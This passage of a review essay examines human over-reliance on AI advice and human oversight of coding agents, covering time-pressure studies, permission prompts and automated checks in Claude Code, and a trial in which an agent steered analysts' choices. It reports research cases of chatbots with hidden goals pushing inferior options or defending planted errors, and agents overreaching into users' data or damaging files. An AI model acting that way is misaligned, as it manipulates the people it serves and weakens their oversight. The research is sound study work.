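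The luggage experiment included too few missed weapons to show whether people in a hurry are more likely to wave through bags that the aid has wrongly cleared, which is the most dangerous case. In each block of 60 bags, the aid gave eight false alarms and missed only one weapon, so each participant saw just two wrongly cleared bags.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) asked people to assign uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an automated recommendation. With 12 seconds per decision instead of 25, participants used the advice less accurately and found the work more demanding. Making the system's reasoning more visible improved their accuracy but did not cancel the effect of the shorter limit, possibly because people need time to take the reasoning in.

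In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report that participants in an earlier experiment detected fewer of the system's errors under a shorter time limit. In their own experiment, 36 military cadets and officers made simulated drone-strike decisions with a limit of 4 or 15 seconds. Neither the time limit nor AI advice detectably changed how often participants attacked, but participants felt less responsible for their choices when they had AI advice or less time. Salatino and colleagues did not report how often participants followed the advice, so we can't tell from the attack rate whether reliance rose.

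A deadline reduces the time available and also causes stress, and either could make people rely on a machine. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (McGuire and Bernkopf, 2023) tested the effect of stress without a deadline. Some of the 80 participants, mostly serving military personnel, first went through a standard procedure that makes people feel judged and out of control. All of them then did a pattern-guessing task with advice from two AI partners, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. When participants disagreed with a partner, they deferred more often to the more accurate one, but stress made no overall difference to how often they deferred. The study had fewer participants than planned and could have missed a small effect. Still, it is some evidence that lack of time matters more than stress. If so, giving operators more time would do more to reduce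 their reliance on the machine than helping them stay calm.

### Advice before or after a first answer

The experiments also differ in when the advice arrives. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this timing in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Their participants acted as doctors to imaginary aliens and worked through logical rules to choose a medicine for each one. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation at once. Others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer.

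In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for twenty minutes, with or without timers on the screen. The timers showed a recommended limit of sixty seconds per alien and turned red when the time was up, but participants didn't have to answer by then. Swaroop and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that matched the participant's answer.

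| | Over-reliance, without → with timers | Seconds per alien | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% |
| Own answer first | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% |
| No advice | – | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% |

Under time pressure, over-reliance rose sharply when people saw the advice first (p = 0.008) and only marginally when they had to answer before seeing it. The measure is imperfect because someone in a hurry can make the same mistake as the AI without following its advice. But this would presumably affect both groups, and the increase was more than twice as large in the group that saw the advice first.

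The order probably matters because it changes how much work people save by accepting the advice. If the recommendation is there from the start, a person who accepts it can skip the puzzle, which is more tempting under a timer. Someone who has already solved the puzzle saves no work by accepting a different answer, and reconsidering takes time, so a person in a hurry may keep the first answer. Swaroop and colleagues cite experiments by Cao and others that fit this account. Participants in those experiments always answered before they saw the advice. Giving them less time to study the problem did not consistently raise reliance, and giving them less time to reconsider after the advice usually lowered it.

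This helps to explain why the effect in the face-matching experiment was so small. Hua and colleagues shortened the time for looking at the faces, but participants answered before they saw the advice and then had unlimited time to reconsider. The order of answer and advice can't be the whole explanation, because luggage screeners saw the aid's advice first and still didn't depend on it more under time pressure, although their aid was not worth depending on.

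Asking people for their own answer before they see the software's is the easiest way to measure reliance, because it shows what they would have done alone. But it also seems to reduce that reliance. Marta sees the software's answer first, as people do in many real jobs, so experiments that begin with an unaided answer may underestimate how a deadline affects her.

If the bank hides the verdict until she has made up her mind, the benefit may be concentrated in certain people and cases. Under time pressure, Swaroop's participants took 14 seconds longer per alien when they had to answer before seeing the advice, and their accuracy rose by only two percentage points. In an exploratory analysis of participants who saw a mix of both orders, the half who over-relied most scored 55% on hard puzzles with advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half did about equally well either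 way.

### Early reliance as a warning sign

If the same people over-rely throughout, an employer could identify them early. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into a more over-reliant group and a less over-reliant group of equal size, first using the first ten minutes and then using the last ten. The early grouping predicted the later one, both without timers (χ² = 19.6) and with them (χ² = 16.1). These values imply that roughly two-thirds of people stayed in the same group, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

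The result is fairly strong given how little information the grouping used. With timers and advice first, a participant completed about fifteen aliens in ten minutes, and only about six of them came with a flawed recommendation. Without timers, the number of flawed recommendations was closer to three. A longer observation period might predict better. However, the analysis combined people who saw the advice first with people who answered first, so some of the apparent consistency may come from which version of the screen they used. Personality questionnaires did not significantly predict who would over-rely, so for now an employer would have to identify those people by watching how they work.

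In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Over-reliance on advice that came first was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it was removed.

A comparison of the two experiments supports this. In the untimed blocks of the smaller experiment, participants who got advice first averaged 48 seconds per alien. In the larger experiment, people who never saw a timer took 76 seconds. Practice alone can't easily explain the gap, because both groups worked for twenty minutes in total. People seem to have learned a quicker way of working during a few minutes of pressure and kept it when they no longer needed it. If so, restoring Marta's sixty-second limit might not restore her checking.

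It could also affect when an employer should look for warning signs. A participant's over-reliance in the first block predicted over-reliance in the remaining three blocks if the first block had timers, but not if it was untimed. The untimed comparison included only 41 people, so that null result is weak evidence. If it holds up, an employer who watched Marta on a quiet morning in her first week would learn little about what she will do after her first month-end rush.

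None of these experiments followed anyone for months, and most compared conditions within a single session. The pathologists came back after two weeks, but they used the AI only in the second round, so even that experiment didn't track how each person's reliance changed. The experiments therefore can't show whether the effect of a deadline outlasts it. Marta might check less on every busy day and go back to normal on every quiet one, for as long as she has the job. Or each busy period might leave her checking a little less on quiet days too. Finding out would require measuring the same clerks on quiet days, repeatedly, over many months of real work.

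## Programmers approving the actions of coding agents

AI companies are well placed to make this kind of long-term measurement because programmers who use AI coding agents approve or reject the agents' actions many times a day, and the software can record each decision. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files and run commands on the programmer's computer. When a programmer asks one to fix a login page, for example, it reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

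According to Anthropic's documentation, a setting called the permission mode determines which actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, need approval. In manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, connect to the network or run a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system. The user sees the command and accepts or refuses it. In plan mode, the agent first writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the code until the user approves. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Bypass mode removes nearly all checks.

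Users often have little to go on when they answer a prompt. Most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but anyone who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains. That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. (Some reports involved both.)

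### An experiment with one dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

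Each session contained one seeded error, in the sense used for Marta. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 errors (13.6%), with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The automated check used in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

(The 137 and the 110 follow from the totals that Anthropic reports.)

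Adding the testers' review to the check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the missed commands looked the least dangerous.

The comparison shows that the check catches far more dangerous commands than people do, but Anthropic does not report how often it blocked harmless ones in the experiment. A check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless, because it would also stop all legitimate work.

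### Did testers get worse during a session?

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic does not give the group sizes, but by the formula used earlier, about 100 testers per group would be enough to detect this difference. The late commands were probably no harder to recognise, since the automated check blocked about the same share of dangerous commands throughout the session.

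However, the comparison is between different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not say how the researchers chose when the command would appear. If they picked the number of preceding prompts at random and nobody dropped out, the early and late groups contained similar people, and the fall in the catch rate is an effect of long sessions. But if, for example, the command appeared after a fixed time, testers who clicked quickly would have gone through more prompts before seeing it, and the late group would contain more of these testers.

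Suppose careful testers catch 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch 2%, however many prompts they have answered. If careful testers make up five-sixths of the early group and one-sixth of the late group, the catch rate falls from 17% to 5% even though no tester has got worse. Real groups are unlikely to differ that sharply, so selection probably explains only part of the fall. Approval times would help show whether the same testers sped up as they went along, but Anthropic doesn't report them.

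People can also approve bad requests even when a long session hasn't tired them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the day's goals required, including reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. The experiment used two action orders and kept the overreaching actions from clustering at the end. Participants still explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions, according to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). However, such actions can look helpful, which makes them harder to recognise as overreach than a clearly dangerous command.

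Anthropic's testers may also have cared less than they would about their own code. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered those questions, 82% were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. A tester who assumed that nothing in the study environment could be harmed might reasonably have approved a request. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The 13.6% is probably too low for programmers who are protecting their own work, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

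Some data from real projects show a similar pattern. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

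Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default for most subscribers, and the same article promotes auto mode as a way to get more work out of the agent. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason for outsiders to repeat the experiment with their own choice of dangerous commands and a count of false alarms. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was persuaded of the main point, that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe, but he adds that the automated check would still let through 11% of the harmful actions.

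### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of over-reliance, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99.9% of them.

The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they still disagree with it. They may scrutinize plans more because plans are written in ordinary language and describe the whole task. But a plan also contains many more decisions to object to than a single command, and a user who rejects a plan can ask for a change. The two rejection rates therefore don't measure how carefully people read.

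The 97% also excludes every action for which users have switched off the prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing certain shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any shell command, and another 43% whose rules covered a whole programming language such as Python. A rule for a whole language is almost as broad, because a Python program can do nearly anything a shell command can. The share of users with standing rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

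Programmers who check the agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% did, but the difference could be due to chance. This matters because some actions, such as reading a file of passwords, can leave no trace in the code.

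Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve actions more freely, but the association remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

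Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without checking them closely. All of these answers are self-reports from a single survey, so they can't show whether inspecting diffs makes developers more careful or whether careful developers are more likely to inspect them.

Self-reports also suggest that programmers check requests less carefully as they get used to them. A third of the respondents in Salerno's survey said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

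Deadlines can reduce checking further. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something described testing whether the generated code worked and then shipping it without reading any of it. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish. Every prompt also holds up the agent while the programmer checks the request. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. These accounts fit the experiments on time pressure, but neither survey compared the same people with and without a deadline.

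### Two readings of what experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions, in which the user stops the agent while it is working, also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and its stopping.)

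These figures could reflect a loss of oversight. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue more generally in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents weaken human oversight. They say that users must pursue their own goals while supervising an agent that produces more than they can read, and that repeated prompts wear down their attention. They also say that the more work users hand over, the less they practise gathering evidence and doubting conclusions, which are the skills that supervision requires.

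Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve confidently worded plans that are easy to skim, training on those approvals would produce more such plans, and users would examine them even less. They present the loop as a risk and don't measure it.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and the user has to keep track of a plan with many steps as it unfolds. The reply is convincing about how hard this is but less so about adaptation, because people may find ways to supervise agents without following every step.

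Anthropic argues that experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly holds that people cannot approve every action in a long chain and should instead decide at set points, chosen according to how risky and reversible an action is.

The size of the increase in interruptions is also open to interpretation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but this was a rise of only four percentage points, while automatic approval rose by more than twenty.

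Interruptions should increase somewhat even if nobody becomes more watchful, because users who no longer see prompts have to interrupt to object. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Users would have to interrupt 21% of automatically approved turns and only 1% of the others to produce it, if interruption rates depended only on the mode and turns were split between modes in the same proportions as sessions. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

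The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the number of interruptions. In Anthropic's data, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In Wu's survey, 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users seem to be checking mainly whether the agent is doing what they asked.

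That kind of monitoring works when a mistake can be undone, but it is a poor substitute for approval when a command deletes a database in under a second, because the user notices too late. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. If the share is similar for coding agents, monitoring could be adequate for most actions, provided something else stops the irreversible ones.

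It is also unclear how much programmers monitor agents. In Wu's survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Yet the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) rarely monitored agents in real time. They focused on planning with the agent beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards. Some took a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer, however, read and approved every line. In the summer of 2025, the developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so monitoring may have seemed unnecessary. People who now leave agents running for hours may behave differently.

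If experienced users had replaced approval with another kind of supervision, those who grant agents the most autonomy should supervise them more in other ways. Wu and colleagues found no sign of this. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review when the agent did ask, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. This favours the first reading, but the evidence covers only checks on actions. To compare the two readings directly, a company would need to plant errors and see whether experienced users stop as many as new users do.

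### How abrupt switches can produce a smooth curve

Anthropic describes the rise in automatic approval as gradual and says this suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". But the published curve is a smoothed average over many users, so it could hide abrupt switches by individual users, like the department's average in the earlier example of a hundred clerks.

In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 20 approve everything automatically from the start. Another 20 begin in manual mode and switch permanently to automatic approval, one every 35 sessions between sessions 50 and 750. The other 60 stay in manual mode. The average rate of automatic approval rises steadily from 20% to 40%.

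In general, if user i switches at session Tᵢ, the average at session n is

A(n) = (number of users with Tᵢ ≤ n) / (number of users).

This curve shows only how the dates of the switches are spread out.

The same average could come from a hundred users who each use automatic approval in 20% of their sessions at first and in 40% by the end. Researchers have to look at individuals to tell the two populations apart. At session 400, when both averages are 30%, the first population has thirty people who always use automatic approval and seventy who never do, while everyone in the second uses it in about three sessions out of ten.

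The curve could rise even if no user's behavior changed. Suppose twenty of a hundred new users always approve automatically and eighty never do. If eighteen of the first group and twenty-seven of the second keep using the product for 750 sessions, automatic approval among those who remain is 40%. The February data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start. In Wu's survey, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2%.

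The software's design makes abrupt switches likely. A permission prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a user tired of answering prompts can stop them for the rest of the session with one choice. A standing rule removes a whole class of future prompts. One of Salerno's interviewees sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions.

Users may still spend gradually less time on prompts before they switch to automatic approval. A user might spend ten seconds on each prompt in the first week, five in the second and one in the third, then turn the prompts off because answering them has become pointless. Tracking the same people's reading times would reveal that decline, but the share of sessions with automatic approval would not. If a user switches without such a decline, the switch itself is the earliest sign, and it is easy to detect because the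 software stores the new setting. An employer who waited for that user's override rate to fall gradually could miss the change, since few prompts would be left to override.

### Programmers' unaided skill

A programmer who has switched off approval prompts can switch them back on, but by then may be less able to judge what they show. Most of the controlled evidence on this comes from students. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment with 55 programming students, 29 of whom had AI help with a coding assessment. The students with AI help scored 89% on average, and the others 69%. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group scored 41% and the others 53%. In the AI group, 48% could accurately recall a line of the code they had just handed in, compared with 85% of the others. The group without AI also did better on a later quiz.

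The AI group therefore handed in better work but remembered less of it. According to Salerno and colleagues, Nishant Balepur and colleagues similarly found that students using coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well. Like the experiment in Turkish schools, both studies show that people failed to learn something, not that they lost a skill they already had.

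Longer-term evidence is more mixed. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for signs of AI help, such as more solutions accepted at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Some users who had joined since AI tools became common later competed in the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which bans AI. Among them, those whose practice showed the largest increase in these signs tended to do better without AI.

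This doesn't show that AI practice is harmless. In Yao's explanation, qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside their own practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. Anyone whose skill suffered would then be missing from the comparison. A programmer who is simply improving would also get more solutions right the first time.

For working programmers, the clearest loss in these sources is knowledge of their own code. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees spent quite a while changing a font size because the agent had written the program. The interviewee was in a similar position to Bainbridge's operator, who has to take over without knowing the state of the plant. Such a programmer may be as skilled as ever but is poorly prepared to judge the next command that affects the same code.

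General skill could also decline because agents now do so much of the work. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. But none of these studies gave experienced programmers the same unaided test before and after months of using an agent, so Mitchell and colleagues' claim about lost skill remains largely untested for this group. Some programmers are taking steps to prevent such a decline. In Wu's survey, 51% said they chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

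## Analysts and chatbot users who follow AI advice

A programmer who doubts an agent's code can run it to see whether it works. Many professional decisions have no such test, because two competent people can disagree without either being wrong. A data analyst, for example, may have two sound ways to measure the same thing. Researchers can't use seeded errors to find out whether the analyst or the AI chose between them, since neither option is an error. They can instead vary the AI's advice at random and see whether people's choices change with it.

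### A trial with no wrong answers

People tend to assume that experts who delegate work to an AI agent keep the important decisions for themselves, as Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of that assumption. Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour using Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative, which offered its members an advisory service. The analysts had to recommend whether to expand the service or end it, and the board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3–4%. Four choices came first, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

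- whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare how farms changed over time, or to compare them directly and adjust for their differences
- whether to assess only the farms that had enrolled or the whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

Both options were defensible each time. But each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to put it above or below the board's threshold, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026).

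For each of the four analytical choices and the final recommendation, the researchers flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. On the analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

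The coin flip is what makes this a measure of decision authority. The coin has no connection with the data or with the analyst's views, so an analyst who decides independently should choose a given option equally often whichever way it lands. If the options are A and B, then

influence = P(analyst chooses A, if the agent favours A) − P(analyst chooses A, if the agent favours B).

The result is 0 if the agent makes no difference and 1 if analysts always follow it. In the trial it was 0.72.

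This figure is easier to interpret than the 86%. Assuming no analyst chose an option just to contradict the agent, the coin determined 72 choices in every 100. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option whatever the coin showed, and the coin matched that choice by luck about half the time. Those 14 matches bring the total number of matches to 86.

In ordinary work, an analyst and an agent may agree because the agent persuaded the analyst or because both prefer the standard method, so how often they agree doesn't show how much the agent influences the analyst. KIberblick reports that when the researchers gave the agent no instructions, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts who use it every day would therefore get much the same advice each time, and nobody could see what they would have done with different advice.

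Marta's bank could use the same method on borderline transfers, where its policy allows either decision. If the software marked a random half of them "hold" and her decisions followed the marks, the marks would be determining the outcomes, even though none of her decisions would be a mistake.

### Was it a mistake to follow the agent?

An analyst with no preference between two sound options loses nothing by choosing the one the agent recommends. Many analysts probably had not formed a view. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

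But analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. Herdagdelen and colleagues report an effect of 53 percentage points, which implies that only about 7% switched when the agent agreed.

The choices also largely determined the final recommendation. Predictions based on the four coin flips alone were right for 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This exploratory analysis covered at most fifty recommendations, so the exact figure is uncertain. The agent's direct push on the recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Analysts may have thought about the recommendation for themselves, but they based it on estimates that the coin flips had shaped.

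When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants still recalled most of their decisions accurately. Those who had followed the agent on every choice were as confident as the rest.

Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully measure its influence. That seems right, although people who don't mention the agent aren't necessarily deceiving themselves. People persuaded by a colleague often give the colleague's reason without naming the colleague, and if the reason is good, it doesn't matter who thought of it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

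People can also fail to object to bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated their options in a financial or emotional decision before and after consulting a chatbot. Two of the three chatbots had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people preferred it roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants still called these two chatbots helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one, so an employer's survey of user satisfaction would have shown a slight drop.

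### How far the trial generalises

The agent in the trial deliberately argued for one side and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. An ordinary agent has default preferences but may argue for them less, so the figure could be lower than 72 points in normal use. The researchers used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

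The trial doesn't show how much of the influence is specific to AI. KIberblick compares it with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion, which also happens in meetings without computers. A confident colleague who spoke first might have had some of the same effect.

Expertise apparently gave little protection. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial, notes that none of experience, education or trust in AI reliably changed the agent's influence. The trial's 50 participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Expertise may also help more when a task has wrong answers. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts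 more often broke the task into parts and examined the output, but finished less as a result. Experts can use their knowledge to spot an invalid solution, but it gives them no reason to reject a valid one that the agent happens to favor.

The agent did improve the work in other ways. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI (about six of 11 analysts) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it (about three of 50), and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. Still, a manager who looked only for errors and delays would have seen good results and no sign that the agent was making most of the choices.

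### What clicks and copying reveal

An employer can record what its staff do on screen more easily than it can give them randomly slanted advice. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, tested whether such records show who over-relies. The 77 participants, recruited from two universities, had 15 minutes for each of three kinds of task with a GPT-4 chatbot: ranking 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen.

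The researchers planted errors in every task and told the chatbot to defend them if anyone objected. The errors were a wrong ranking of the survival items, 11 altered facts for the article and 20 false claims about Copenhagen for the trip. For the article and the trip, the researchers measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that ended up in the participant's work. For the ranking, they measured how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it, rescaled to run from the group's lowest score to its highest.

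A browser extension logged mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deletions and pauses of more than three seconds. The analysis then went through several steps:

1. The researchers turned each action into a list of 37 numbers that encoded what it was, when it happened, on which page, and details such as the length of the pasted text.
2. They cut each session into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, each starting one second after the last.
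3. They trained neural networks to compress each window into a short code from which the network could reconstruct the original actions. Windows with similar behaviour tend to get similar codes.
4. A clustering program grouped windows whose codes lay close together. It found 154 clusters.
5. The researchers kept 54 clusters in which the over-reliance scores were similar in two parts of the data, a training set and a test set. In 18 of the 54, the scores were significantly high or low.

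They then read typical sequences from these clusters, compared them with what participants wrote about their strategies, and described five patterns. (They give slightly different participant counts in different places, hence the ranges.)

| Behaviour | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance | Task and participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5–6 copy-and-paste actions a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | 1–3 a minute, sometimes with editing afterwards | Trip, 32–36 |
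| Reading the task first | Never seen | Scrolling and pausing on the task page soon after the start | Article, 22; trip, 11–13 |
| Consulting the chatbot | 3–4 page switches in ten seconds, one for each item ranked | One look at the answer, then several items ranked in a row | Ranking, 24–25 |
| Editing | Fast, rough scrolling, then a long copy or paste | Small changes at precise points in the text | Article, 34–36 |
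| Pausing before a prompt | A long pause, then typing and deleting a question to the chatbot | Never seen | Ranking, 9 |

The last pattern is the most surprising, because a pause and a follow-up question look like checking. Participants had doubts, and one asked the chatbot, "But there is no air on the moon?" But they were questioning the same chatbot that had made the error, and it had instructions to defend its answer. One participant wrote that the chatbot "convinced me". If Marta asked the software why it had marked a transfer "release", her question might be logged as a check, although she would have learned nothing new about the customer.

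### How strong the patterns are

It is unclear how well any of these patterns would identify an over-reliant person. The paper's main text describes clusters as high or low in over-reliance but gives no figure for how accurately a pattern predicts an individual's score. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model.

If the scores had nothing to do with the clusters, two or three of the 54 should still pass a significance test at the usual 5% threshold by chance. Eighteen passed, but the clusters aren't independent. A 15-minute session contains 891 overlapping ten-second windows, all with the same person's score. If the tests treated these windows as separate people, they would overstate the evidence.

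The test set can't independently confirm the five patterns either, because the researchers used it to choose which clusters to keep. The main text also doesn't specify whether the test set came from different people or only from different stretches of the same people's activity. To validate the patterns, someone would have to fix them in advance and look for them in a new group of people.

The scoring may also create some of the association. A participant who pastes six long paragraphs into an itinerary will probably include more of the twenty false claims than one who writes a short itinerary, even if neither checks anything. Because each window has the score for the whole task, the method can't show when over-reliance happened. A participant who checked carefully for ten minutes and then pasted everything in a rush would get a high score for all fifteen minutes.

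The time limit could also explain some of the behaviour. Liu and colleagues made it short enough that people would need the chatbot to finish, and they had no comparison group with more time. Frequent copying may therefore reflect hurry as much as misplaced trust.

### Comparing work with and without AI

Copying and page switches mean different things in different jobs. The offloading score, which Padmakumar and colleagues tested on programmers, is more general because it estimates the share of steps that the AI saved. Software first divides a recording of keystrokes, clicks and screenshots into steps, such as fixing a feature or writing documentation. For each step that involved AI, a language model writes out the actions an average person would have taken to reach the same goal alone. These actions replace the AI-assisted steps in a counterfactual workflow, and the score compares its length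 with that of the real one.

Padmakumar and colleagues checked whether these imaginary workflows were realistic. Human judges rated over 85% of sampled steps as plausible (at least 3 on a five-point scale). The workflows also resembled real people's work on the same task more than real work on related tasks. The score fell by 7% to 13% when the researchers removed AI-assisted steps, and it stayed stable when they used a different language model or reworded the steps. These tests show that the score responds sensibly to the amount of AI help, but not that a particular programmer would have followed the workflow the model generated.

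The score is based on an average person, so it can misstate how much work a particular user has handed over. In the earlier example, 12 steps instead of an estimated 20 gave a score of 0.4. An expert who would have needed only 15 steps has handed over 20% of the work, and a novice who would have needed 30 has handed over 60%, but both would also score 0.4. The score wouldn't reveal deskilling either, because the average person's 20 steps would stay the same even if the expert gradually became a novice.

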